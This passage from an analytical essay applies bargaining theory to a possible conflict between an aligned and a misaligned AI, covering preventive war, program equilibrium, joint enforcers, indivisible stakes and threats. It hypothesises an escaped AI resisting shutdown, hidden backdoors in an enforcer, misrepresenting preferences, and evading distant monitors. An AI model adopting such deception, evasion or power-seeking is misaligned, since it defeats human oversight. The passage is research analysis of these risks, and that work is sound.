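A slow shift in power gives the two sides time to adjust their shares. In the two-period example, suppose that the declining side's chance of winning falls steadily from 0.8 at the start to 0.2 at the end, instead of dropping halfway through. The rising side's threat is strongest after a third of the time, when it has a 0.4 chance of winning the two-thirds of the prize that remain, which is worth about 0.43 after its losses. The rising side needs at least this much in total, so the declining side can get up to 1.57, more than the 1.5 it expects from an immediate attack. The declining side gets nearly everything at first, and the rising side gets most of the prize later. If they choose the shares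 carefully, neither side ever does better by fighting.

Gradual transfers fail if AI progress comes in jumps or if most of the value at stake lies in the distant future. If power shifts over five years but the AIs want to use the stars for billions of years, the rising side can hand over almost none of that value during the shift, so even a steady shift has the same effect as a sudden one.

Powell suggests that loans or aid from outsiders could help a rising side pay more in advance. If a third party lent the rising side 0.25 in the original example, it could give its rival 1.25 in the first period and 0.3 in the second, for a total of 1.55, which would be enough to prevent an attack. But the lender would later have to collect the debt from a side that had become very powerful. A lender without its own means of defence would probably see no reason to trust a superintelligence to repay.

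Growth limits avoid this difficulty by stopping the rising side from becoming strong enough to break the deal. In the example, a limit would have to keep the declining side's chance of winning at 0.4 or higher. The shutdown of AI chips in the AI Futures Project's second scenario is an extreme version of such a limit. A limit fails if one side can grow on undeclared machines, find better methods for its permitted chips, or get help from a developer outside the agreement. The original problem returns when the limit expires, unless the AIs have used the time to build devices that make their promises binding.

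Mutual dependence discourages war by making it more damaging to both sides. An AI that needs people to run its power stations loses more by attacking them, and people who need the AI's medicines lose more by shutting it down. In the earlier calculation, losses from war of 0.2 to each side would be just enough to deter the preventive attack.

But both sides have to remain dependent on each other. Suppose each would lose 0.2 in a war now, but the rising side would lose only 0.1 in a later war because robots will have replaced its human workers. The declining side expects 1.4 from attacking now. In the second period, its rival could again insist on 0.7, so the best peace it can trust is worth only 1.3. It therefore attacks, even though both sides still depend on each other. People may face this problem with any AI that needs their labour only temporarily.

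### When keeping the peace costs more than war

Most bargaining models include the losses from fighting but leave out the expense of preparing to fight. A side may have to keep weapons, guards and inspectors for as long as its rival exists, and it can stop paying for them if it wins a war.

In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States would have to be ready at any moment to inflict greater losses than it suffered. He thought this would deter an attack, but he feared that the cost of staying ready indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to "some form of dictatorial government", and that the country might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

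Powell treats the resources used for deterrence as a separate mechanism because it doesn't require a shift in power. Suppose a war would destroy 15% of the prize's value in every later year, so the two sides together expect 0.85 of the prize from fighting. If they use up a combined 16% of its value every year deterring each other, peace leaves only 0.84 to divide, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

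War can be the better option even when deterrence uses up less of the prize than war would destroy. A side that secretly built up its forces and attacked while its rival had only its usual defences would have a better chance of winning. Powell adds the value of this advantage to what deterrence uses up. In the same example, suppose that deterrence uses up 10% of the prize, and that the two sides' best surprise build-ups would together change the aligned AI's chance of winning by 0.1. War would leave 0.85 of the prize, so the advantage is worth 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. The total is 0.185, which is more than the 0.15 that war would destroy.

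AIs that care about the distant future may find permanent defence spending especially hard to accept. A war that used up three years of both sides' output would be worse than ten years of peace in which defence used 1% of output. Over a thousand years, however, that defence would use ten years of output, so war would be the better choice, but only if victory ended the need for defence. An AI that defeated one rival might still need to watch for others, including new systems that its own side builds.

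To keep the peace, people would have to pay for permanent surveillance, among other things. Automated inspection and stronger defences could lower the cost over time, and the two sides could save much more by disarming together. But each would then have to trust the other not to rearm in secret, which is why Powell counts costly peace as another commitment problem.

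## How AIs might bind themselves to a settlement

A government that promises not to rearm can't show its rival how it will decide whether to keep the promise, and it can't stop a later government from breaking it. Advanced AIs might be able to do both. A rival could in principle read the software that produces an AI's decisions, and two AIs could build a third system whose goal is to carry out their agreement.

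### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two AIs are equally strong, each holds half of the prize, and fighting reduces each one's payoff by 0.1. Each can attack or hold back. If both attack, each has an even chance of winning. If only one attacks, surprise gives it an 80% chance. The table shows each AI's expected payoff, with the aligned AI's first.

| | Misaligned AI holds back | Misaligned AI attacks |
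|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI holds back | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.70 |
| Aligned AI attacks | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking is better for each AI whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 0.40, although peace would give each of them 0.50.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the game by having each player submit a computer program that makes the choice. He uses John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each AI could submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise, attack". Two copies match, so both AIs hold back and get 0.50 each. If one AI submits any other program, its rival attacks, and the AI that switched gets at most 0.40. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

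He proves a similar result for games in general. Programs can support any outcome that the players could produce by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Each program contains the punishment, so no court has to impose it. But, as with the inspected copies described earlier, the program that the rival reads must be the one in control, and its owner must also be unable to replace it afterwards.

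Like DiGiovanni and Clifton's simplest device, this equilibrium is fragile because it requires identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program written in C++ and one written in Python will defect against each other even if both follow the same rule.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, instead of comparing the opponent's source code with its own. It cooperates only if it finds a proof. Programs with different code can therefore qualify for cooperation, and no opponent can exploit the program by defecting.

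What happens when two such programs meet is less obvious, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, provides the answer. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs hold back. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and hold back, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the proof exists, so both programs find it and hold back. The 2016 paper extends this result to programs that can search only for a limited time.

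Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find. They prefer programs that simulate their opponent, like the one DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted for hidden information. Oesterheld (2018) designed the basic version in *Robust program equilibrium* and compared it to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. If the program skips the simulation 1% of the time and simply holds back, a rival that always attacks expects 0.403 in the example, still well below the 0.50 from peace. Two such programs would run about 100 simulations of each other on average, which could take a lot of computing power if each simulation runs an entire AI.

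A third AI makes simulation much harder. If every program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how many layers of simulation to run. They also show that without a shared list, simulation can't support every settlement that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

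Partial knowledge of a rival can also be useful. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues model programs that receive only probabilities about which program they face in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). In their computer experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information increased both the cooperation that players could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. If the programs learn nothing about each other, the players face the ordinary dilemma.

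AI systems can already read simple programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025) gave language models 239 short programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to read another system's policy approximately, because exact program equilibrium is hard to implement.

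An accuracy of 88% would leave a large risk of war. Suppose that each AI in the example can tell with that accuracy whether its rival has submitted a conditional program, and that their mistakes are independent. Both would still do better by using a conditional program than by always attacking (0.48 compared with 0.44), but at least one would attack by mistake in 23% of standoffs. Reading a neural network with hidden goals is also much harder than reading a short Python script.

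### What conditional commitments can achieve

People already use conditional commitments. A shop promises to match any competitor's price, and each party to a contract is bound only if the other signs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) examines what such commitments could achieve if players had every device they might want. Clifton argues that his list is complete by relying on what the theorem implies for efficient outcomes, where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The full theorem also covers inefficient outcomes. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, one set of devices can support every outcome, or lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Neither player has to commit, since both can still play the original game.

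The theorem assumes that both players know the game and each other's payoffs, and that each device can respond to the other player's device. Every device must also select a definite action against every possible opposing device, which rules out some promises that look reasonable. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, here the text of the advertisement, rather than on the resulting action.

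The players must also be able to draw lots together. In one of the paper's examples, two players can each fight or give up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one gives up, the other gets 10, and if both give up, neither gets anything. Fighting is always better for each player, so without commitments each gets 2. If they chose at random but independently, they could get at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both would fight and sometimes both would give up. If they use a fair lottery to decide who gives up, each gets 5 on average.

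The players can run the lottery themselves, without a trusted outsider. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3. One player wins if the result is below 0.5, and the other wins if it is higher. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't influence the odds.

Kalai and colleagues call their devices mathematical constructs and leave open who would build them and how well they would work if the players could see only part of them. Their theorem also allows very many equilibria. In the fighting example, a lottery could give one player 8 on average and the other 2, or the reverse, and each player might insist on the version that favours it. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a seller and a buyer who must both sign the same contract out of many, and expect the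 two to settle on one if they can talk first.

The two AIs would also have difficulty making a commitment last. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, the rising side would gain by breaking the treaty in the second period, so a program that controlled only its decision in the first period wouldn't stop it. The program would have to stay in control after the rising side had become much more capable, with new hardware and plenty of time to find a way to rewrite itself.

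### Building a joint successor

The two AIs could instead hand their power to a new system. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to a merger between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each hides information from the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the managers of a larger company have more trouble getting everyone to serve its interests. Dai suggests merging might be a much better option for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

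The AIs would first have to agree on the new system's design, including what each side gets and how the system should handle events that neither has foreseen. Using such a system doesn't make the bargaining easier, but it allows the result to bind both sides.

The two sides would then build the system at a site that both could watch. Each would want to inspect the hardware, code and training data. If the training procedure were exactly reproducible, each side could also repeat it on its own machines and check that the weights matched.

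Next, both sides would transfer weapons, factories and computing power to the successor in small steps. The order and size of these steps matter when the sides differ in strength. Suppose the aligned AI has 70 units of military force and its rival has 30, and that each unit is equally useful to whoever holds it. If both hand over 20 units, the aligned AI has 50 left, and its rival and the successor have 50 between them. The aligned AI could then break the agreement with an even chance of winning. If the two sides instead hand over the same total in proportion to their strength, 28 units and 12, the aligned AI has 42 against a combined 58. Proportional transfers also keep the weaker side from running out first.

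Finally, the original AIs would shut down or accept the successor's authority. A simultaneous shutdown is dangerous while the successor is weak, because an AI that stayed on a little longer could take everything. The originals should therefore keep running until the successor can defeat either of them. Even then, neither side could easily prove that it had deleted every copy of itself. An escaped AI might leave a backup on a forgotten server, to be restarted years later.

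A successor can also leave the original AIs in place and only enforce the terms between them, as Consensus-1 does in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. This is less drastic for the aligned AI's principals, who would otherwise lose the system that represents them. But the original AIs could continue to develop, so the enforcer would have to keep up with them.

### Merging two goals

*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes AIs that merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions. The simplest way is to have the successor maximise a weighted sum:

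w × A + (1 − w) × M

Here, A is how much the aligned AI's principals value an outcome and M is how much the misaligned AI values it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sides negotiate the weight w, which is between 0 and 1. When both weights are above zero, an outcome that maximises this sum cannot be changed to make one side better off without making the other worse off.

Suppose each side values its share of a prize at the square root of that share. If the successor gives both sides' goals equal weight, it divides the prize equally. If it gives people's goal a weight of 0.6, they get 69% of the prize, and a weight of 0.7 gets them 84%.

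The weights depend on what each side could get without a merger. Suppose the aligned AI has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1 and its rival's by 0.05. Both sides would then prefer a merger to war if the weight on the aligned AI's goal were between about 0.43 and 0.79. If each side were equally likely to win, this range would fall to between 0.30 and 0.66. An AI that could do more damage to people in a war could also hold out for a larger weight on its own goal. Merging therefore preserves the balance of power between the original AIs, including any part that rests on threats.

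A weighted sum of utilities works badly for two risk-neutral parties that want the same prize. If w, the weight on people's utility, is even slightly above 0.5, the successor gives people the whole prize, because each unit adds more to the sum when people get it. The misaligned AI would get nothing, so it would rather fight. The two sides could avoid this by making the successor's goal a fixed division of the prize. Clifton describes a similar arrangement, a "value handshake", in which the successor's goal is to act according to the treaty.

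The weighted sum is more useful when the two sides have different tastes. In the earlier example, people place 0.8 of the total value on Earth and 0.2 on space, and the misaligned AI places 0.1 on Earth and 0.9 on space. If the weight on people's values is anywhere between about 0.11 and 0.82, the successor gives people all of Earth and the AI all of space. The two sides therefore wouldn't need to agree on an exact weight, but each would have a reason to lie about its tastes. A misaligned AI that pretended to care a lot about Earth might get people to give up more in exchange for it.

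Fixed weights are also inefficient if the two sides disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that a machine serving two players should, over time, give more weight to the goals of whichever player's beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Both players prefer this to fixed weights because it works like a bet. Each expects its own predictions to be right, so each is happy to accept less influence if they turn out wrong in exchange for more if they turn out right.

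People could lose nearly all their influence in such a bet. Suppose the weights start out equal, and the misaligned AI assigns an 80% chance to each of three independent events, while people assign each a 20% chance. Each event that happens multiplies the AI's weight relative to people's by four, so if all three happen, people's weight falls from 50% to about 1.5%. A superintelligence would probably make better predictions than most people, so its human partners should be careful about agreeing to this kind of merger, however efficient it looks in advance.

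### What a joint enforcer needs

A joint enforcer is an AI that rival parties design together to uphold their agreement. Each side must be able to check what the enforcer will do and confirm that the system running is the one it inspected. Access to a neural network's weights isn't enough if nobody can tell which goals they produce. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which are used to study a network's internal workings, among the abilities that could make commitments verifiable. But if the misaligned AI is much better than its rival at designing AIs, it might write a design that the rival can read but not fully understand.

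Each side also has to be confident that the other hasn't hidden a flaw in the enforcer, such as a secret instruction that makes it switch sides years later. Suppose the agreement gives the aligned AI 0.70 of the prize and the misaligned AI 0.30, war is worth 0.60 and 0.25 to them, and a side betrayed by the enforcer gets nothing. The aligned AI should accept the enforcer only if it thinks the risk of betrayal is below about 14%. For the misaligned AI, the limit is about 17%.

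These limits are much stricter when the prize is more valuable. If the prize were ten times as valuable and the damage from war stayed the same, fighting would be worth 0.69 to the aligned AI and 0.295 to its rival. The aligned AI could tolerate a risk of only about 1.4%, and its rival about 1.7%. An enforcer reliable enough for a dispute over data centres might therefore not be reliable enough for a division of space.

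The enforcer needs enough force to make cheating unattractive, but it doesn't need to be able to defeat everyone at once. In the preventive-war example, the rising side has an 80% chance of winning a war in the second period, would suffer 0.1 in war damage, and gets 0.4 from the treaty. If the enforcer fights for whichever side keeps the treaty and reduces that chance to 50% or less, the rising side does no better by fighting. More force would deter cheating more reliably, but it would also leave both sides helpless if the enforcer had the wrong goal.

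To build a joint enforcer, two AIs would have to give it the goal they intend, which the misaligned AI's developers failed to do with theirs. But the two AIs may know far more than those developers about how training produces goals, and each will look for errors that favour the other. The misaligned AI has reason to want a reliable method, since a badly trained enforcer could turn on it as easily as on people. A goal limited to enforcing one treaty may also be easier to specify than everything that people care about.

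But the existence of an aligned AI doesn't prove that anyone can align AIs reliably. Its developers might have succeeded partly by luck, and a technique that worked once could fail for a more capable system. Enforcing even a simple treaty requires judgement, such as deciding whether a new telescope is also a weapon, or whether a distant colony still belongs to the side that founded it. Small errors in the enforcer's understanding of the treaty could matter much more after it has controlled space for a thousand years.

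AIs might be able to make weaker commitments earlier. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* doesn't assume that AIs can verify each other's source code or bind themselves completely in one step. An AI could begin with a partial commitment, such as delegating later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or adopting strong norms of impartial bargaining in a document that others can audit. It could then add more specific commitments as it learned about its rival. These commitments are easier to evade than a joint enforcer would be, but they don't require both sides to hand over their weapons.

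### Why capable AIs might still lack these devices

Clifton gives three reasons to doubt that very capable AIs would have these devices when they needed them. One is competitive pressure early in the development of advanced AI. An AI may be able to design a more transparent successor, but doing so could take time and computing power it needs to keep up with its rival.

If both AIs devoted a fifth of their computing power to transparency, their relative positions might not change, but if only one did, the other could overtake it. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other to start. They would need a credible commitment to do this work together before they had the tools to make such commitments credible. The pressure to wait should be weaker if progress is slow, or if one side is far enough ahead that it could delay without losing its lead.

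Another reason is that AIs may be able to start a war before they can inspect each other. At that stage, they might also be unable to build a successor that another AI would trust, or to understand their own thinking well enough to foresee a conflict. Clifton thinks that AIs in this period may not be much better than people at solving commitment and information problems. An escaped AI could then face its first serious standoff while people are already trying to shut it down.

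The remaining reason is the computational limit on disclosure described earlier, which greater intelligence might not remove. Simulating a huge AI civilisation would take a lot of computation, and a rival might be unable to confirm that the information it received was genuine. This limit matters most for complex civilisations in the distant future. Two AIs might avoid it by building a reliable enforcer while they were still fairly simple, but they would have to do so under the pressures of the early period.

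### How better commitments can make war more likely

Clifton's warning about partial progress applies especially to threats. When AIs can make more credible commitments, they may commit to carrying out threats more often, and the total losses from conflict may increase.

Suppose the misaligned AI demands an extra 0.05 of the prize and threatens war if refused. War would leave the misaligned AI 0.05 worse off than under the present settlement. The aligned AI would lose somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and only the aligned AI knows the exact figure. Both sides know the probability, c, that the misaligned AI's commitment device will force it to carry out the threat.

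The aligned AI gives in if c times its loss from war is more than 0.05. If c is 0.3, it gives in only one time in six. The misaligned AI would then gain less from these concessions than it would lose in the wars that follow some of the refusals, so it makes no threat and there is no war. If a better device raises c to 0.5, the aligned AI gives in half the time, and the threat becomes worthwhile. Half of the refusals lead to war, so the better device raises the chance of war from zero to 25%.

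Even a perfect commitment device would leave the chance of war at 25%, because the aligned AI would give in three times out of four but every refusal would lead to war. If the misaligned AI also knew exactly how much its rival would lose, it would make the threat only when it knew the aligned AI would give in. There would then be no war, but people would get a smaller share.

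## Stakes that cannot be divided

In the bargaining model, the two AIs can split the prize at any point, as they could split money. If the prize comes only in large pieces, every possible division may fall outside the bargaining range. With the usual odds and costs, both sides prefer peace if the aligned AI gets between 0.60 and 0.75 of the prize. If there were only two equal pieces, it could get 0, 0.5 or 1, and no division would prevent war. Three equal pieces would be enough, because two-thirds is inside the range.

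In general, some division will work if each piece is smaller than the width of the bargaining range. Seven equal pieces are enough for a range 0.15 wide. If the prize is ten times as valuable and the range shrinks to 0.015, the two sides need 67 pieces.

### What the two AIs might be unable to split

Space easily passes this test, since it contains billions of galaxies. The two sides wouldn't need to explore it before dividing it. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, when they had no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. Indivisible stakes are not among the three causes of war Goldstein focuses on, and Delaney agrees with Fearon that they are a less convincing cause than the others.

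Earth is harder to divide. People could give the misaligned AI part of the land, but its factories might heat or poison the atmosphere everyone shares. People might also refuse on principle to give up any of the planet.

Final control over force is even harder to divide. If two AIs share command of all the weapons, someone has to decide what happens when they disagree, and whoever decides has final control. Taking turns wouldn't help, because the AI that went first could refuse to give up control when its turn ended. But each side wants final control largely because the other could use it to take everything else. If the side in control could bind itself to respect the agreed division, the other would have much less reason to fight for control. The two could also give control to a joint enforcer.

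The most difficult candidate for an indivisible stake is what each side does inside its own share. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which defence is easier than attack, so every star system can govern itself safely. One system could still create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, and the others might be unable to stop it. An aligned AI whose principals object to suffering anywhere would therefore still care what happens in the other side's share.

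Such an objection makes a settlement harder to reach, but it doesn't make the stake indivisible if people care about the amount of suffering. Suppose that the misaligned AI creates suffering wherever it has resources, and that people consider each unit it holds a third as bad as a unit of their own is good. A 0.70 share is worth 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 to them. War is worth only 0.50 because it carries a 30% chance that they lose and the AI creates suffering everywhere. The objection raises the smallest share they would accept from 0.60 to 0.625. A stronger objection would move that share closer to 0.70 but never above it, and the misaligned AI would still accept any division that left people with up to 0.75.

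The problem is worse if people consider any amount of the practice intolerable. Giving the misaligned AI a smaller share would then not be a compromise, because the practice could continue in even a single star system.

Some actions could physically endanger both sides. Forethought mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If a reckless experiment could trigger it, a border would protect neither side. Both AIs would want to ban such experiments, so they would mainly have to agree on which experiments were dangerous and how to check that neither side was running them.

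### Side payments

The usual remedy for an indivisible stake is to give it to one side and compensate the other. Fearon notes that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

Suppose that Earth can't be split and that both AIs place half of the total value on it and half on space. People could keep Earth and between 20% and 50% of space, and both sides would prefer this to war. If Earth were worth 80% of the total to both, people couldn't offer enough to keep it, because even all of space would be worth only 0.20 to the misaligned AI, which expects 0.25 from fighting. Side payments work only if one side has enough of something else that the other wants. They work better if the two sides value Earth and space differently, as they probably do.

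States often refuse such payments even when they could afford them. The Franco-Prussian War arose from a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle, the two candidates could have taken turns, but Fearon says this would have violated so many conventions that it was unworkable at home. He also argues that nationalism has made trading territory harder for leaders than it was in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In his view, stakes are usually indivisible because of domestic politics rather than their own nature. A misaligned AI has no voters to satisfy, but its rival's principals might regard any sale of land on Earth as a betrayal.

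### Drawing lots

If neither side can pay the other enough to give up the stake, they can draw lots for it. Fearon's example is Mafia bosses, who apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

Suppose that the two AIs want a stake that only one of them can have, with the usual odds and costs of war. If they hold a lottery that gives the aligned AI a 70% chance of winning it, the aligned AI expects 0.70 instead of the 0.60 it would expect from war, and the misaligned AI expects 0.30 instead of 0.25. Any lottery that gives the aligned AI between a 60% and a 75% chance is better for both than war.

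Their incentives change once they know the result.

| | Expects from the draw | Gets by accepting a loss | Expects from fighting after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Misaligned AI | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |

Whichever AI loses the draw would do better to fight unless something binds it to the result. The favourite is less likely to lose, but it has more to gain from breaking its promise to accept a loss. If both AIs foresee this, the draw is pointless because they will fight whatever the result.

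Each side could put up a deposit that it would forfeit if it refused to accept the result. The aligned AI's deposit would have to be worth more than 0.60 and its rival's more than 0.25, and both would have to be held where their owners couldn't seize them. Alternatively, handing over the stake could itself change the balance of power. If the stake were a weapons network that left the loser almost no chance of winning a war, the loser would have no reason to fight once the winner controlled it, but it would have a strong reason to attack before the handover was complete.

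Such a lottery over Earth would give people a 30% chance of losing it, which they may find horrifying. A war would carry the same risk, along with the damage from fighting.

### Why Powell calls this a commitment problem

Powell's argument compares fighting over an indivisible stake with holding a lottery for it. Fighting, however complicated, gives each side some chance of getting the stake and destroys some of its value on average. A lottery with the same chances and no destruction is better for both sides. An indivisible stake can't explain war by itself, because there is always an agreement that both sides prefer. An explanation must also show why they can't trust each other to keep that agreement.

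Powell compares a conflict over indivisible stakes to a contract dispute. Both parties prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if each has about the same chance of winning either way, but arbitration is useless if the loser can still go to court. The same argument covers parties that like risk and parties that would gain by striking first, so he reduces Fearon's three explanations to two, private information and commitment problems.

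Other political scientists give indivisibility a larger role. In Powell's summary, Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that territory can come to seem indivisible as a dispute drags on. Goddard argues that whether a stake seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while bargaining. An aligned AI that publicly defended Earth as humanity's birthright might therefore make a later compromise harder. Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues, but he denies that this explains why they fight instead of drawing lots.

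His proof assumes that both sides agree on the odds of winning. If private information or different readings of the same evidence lead each side to overrate its own chances, they may be as unable to agree on the odds for a lottery as on a division.

Clifton still lists "indivisibility and inability to randomize" as a cause of conflict separate from the inability to commit. But two AIs that can make binding commitments should have little trouble drawing lots for an indivisible stake, since each can contribute a secret number to a fair draw. For them, indivisibility is a separate cause only if something else rules out a lottery.

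### When a party refuses both payment and lottery

A moral objection could rule out a lottery. Powell treats losing a war and losing a lottery as equally bad, apart from the war's damage, but the aligned AI's principals might think it wrong to agree to a 30% chance that billions of minds will suffer, even if a war carried the same risk.

Suppose that people consider agreeing to a draw a wrong equivalent to a loss of m. A 70% chance in the draw is then worth 0.70 − m to them, so they would rather fight if m is more than 0.10. Better odds could make up for a slightly stronger objection, but the misaligned AI won't accept less than a 25% chance, so no draw satisfies both sides if m is above 0.15. For a prize ten times as valuable, with m measured as a fraction of that prize, an objection above 0.015 is enough to rule out every draw. Indivisibility is not a commitment problem in this case, and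 no enforcement device would help, because people object to the agreement itself and would refuse it even if they were certain that the AI would keep it.

Some people hold such objections absolutely. Many moral theories include side constraints, rules that forbid an act even when it would lead to a better result. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) says that a trade can't require someone to do what they consider forbidden, but he thinks this leaves many opportunities for bargains between people with different moral views. A vegetarian who believes that eating meat is wrong can pay someone else to give it up without breaking any rule of their own. By the same reasoning, people might refuse to sell the misaligned AI permission to cause suffering but still be willing to pay it to stop.

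The objection therefore blocks fewer settlements than it first seems to. It is strongest when the other side won't give up the practice in exchange for any concession people could accept, which leaves only a lottery or war. People who then choose war must believe that agreeing to a risk of suffering is much worse than running the same risk by fighting, and that the difference justifies the deaths a war would cause.

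Strict moral rules can also make agreements easier to keep. Ord points out that someone who considers breaking promises forbidden is easier to trust, whereas under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, a person should break a deal if nothing enforces it and their reputation is safe. An aligned AI with a strict rule against breaking promises would accept losing the draw even though it expected 0.60 from fighting. But its rival would need some way to confirm that the AI followed the rule.

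Ord also compares lotteries with payments. In his example, two people have one afternoon to work together and each prefers a different project. They could toss a coin, or the person whose project they choose could redirect some donations to the other's favourite charity. In the case he draws, some of the payments are better for both people than the lotteries. The two AIs should therefore try to agree on a payment before they resort to a lottery.

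### Paying the misaligned AI to give up a practice

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could trade with an indifferent majority to get those minds treated better, if this requires little sacrifice from the majority. A settlement between the two AIs could similarly require one side to give up a practice in return for more resources.

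Suppose the settlement gives people 0.70 of the prize and the misaligned AI 0.30. The AI tests its designs on simulated minds that suffer, and as before, people count each unit of its resources as a loss of a third of a unit. The settlement is therefore worth 0.60 to them. The AI could use minds that don't suffer, but its resources would then be 5% less useful to it, so it would need a share of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.316, to be as well off. People would be better off without the practice as long as they kept more than 0.60. Both sides therefore benefit if people give the AI between about 0.016 and 0.10 of the prize in exchange for ending the practice.

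The table shows what happens if they agree on a transfer of 0.03.

| | Worth to people | Worth to the misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| No conduct clause | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The AI takes the payment and stops | 0.67 | 0.3135 |
| The AI takes the payment and secretly continues | 0.56 | 0.33 |

If the practice were more important to the AI, the AI would need a larger share to give it up. Once giving it up made the AI's resources more than 25% less useful, that share would exceed 0.40, and people would do better to tolerate the practice. An AI whose main goal was to create suffering would not accept a larger share in exchange for giving up the practice.

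The AI gains 0.0165 by cheating, and people end up worse off than if they had offered nothing. If the only penalty were losing the extra 0.03, inspectors would need at least a 55% chance of catching the AI to deter cheating. A deposit of 0.10 would reduce the required chance to about 17%. Ord recommends such deposits for ordinary moral trades, because a large enough one can deter cheating even when the chance of discovery is low.

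Distant inspectors might have almost no chance of catching the AI if it cheats. Forethought expects that computers running happy minds and computers running other minds would look about the same from space. In its example, someone on Earth trades with someone in the Andromeda galaxy, and news that the other party has cheated takes 2 million years to arrive, while the cheater benefits from the deal.

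Forethought therefore proposes putting a superintelligent guard, or "nightwatchman", on every probe that leaves the solar system, with enough power to overrule everyone in the new colony. The guard would audit how the colony used its computers, watch for industrial build-up and new superintelligences that might disable it, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the guard on board. In a settlement between the two AIs, it would serve as a joint enforcer. This job is much wider than guarding a border, which only requires detecting ships and weapons, because the guard would have to understand what a computer is calculating.

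The misaligned AI would probably also want compensation for giving up final control inside its own territory and for the risk that audits might reveal its military secrets. In the example, the clause is worthwhile only if monitoring and any extra compensation use up less than about 0.084 of the prize. A flaw shared by every copy of the guard could endanger every colony at once. Varied designs would reduce that danger but increase the chance that at least one was faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

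The two sides would also need a definition of suffering that a guard could apply. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which physical structures produce it. The AIs might find it easier to list the kinds of minds each side may run, though they would have to update the list as they invented new kinds.

Even with perfect monitoring, people can't tell what the AI would have done without the payment. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust and thinks contract law can't solve it. If the AI had already planned to switch to minds that don't suffer, people would be giving away 0.03 of the prize for nothing. Ord finds the problem smallest in short-term deals between people who know each other's character, and a permanent treaty with a misaligned AI meets neither condition. Once the AI knows that people will pay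 to end a practice, it also has a reason to invent one or threaten to start one.

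## Incompatible demands and threats

Even if two AIs know each other's strength exactly and can make any binding commitment, they still have to choose among the many divisions that both prefer to war. Each gains by committing first to the division it likes best. If both do this, their commitments can be incompatible.

### A game of chicken

Suppose the two AIs are equally strong and each would lose 0.30 of the prize's value by going to war, so each expects 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 from fighting. The aligned AI can commit to demanding 50% of the prize or ask for only 30%, while the misaligned AI can commit to demanding 70% or ask for only 50%. If the two figures total 100% or less, each AI gets its figure plus half of any remainder. If they total more, the AIs fight. The table shows what each AI gets, with the aligned AI first.

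| | Misaligned AI asks for 50% | Misaligned AI demands 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI asks for 30% | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| Aligned AI demands 50% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20 |

This is a version of Chicken. The aligned AI should demand 50% if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to demand 70%. The misaligned AI should demand 70% if it thinks the aligned AI is less than 25% likely to demand 50%. If both hold these beliefs, they rationally make incompatible demands and go to war, even though neither misjudged the other's strength or losses.

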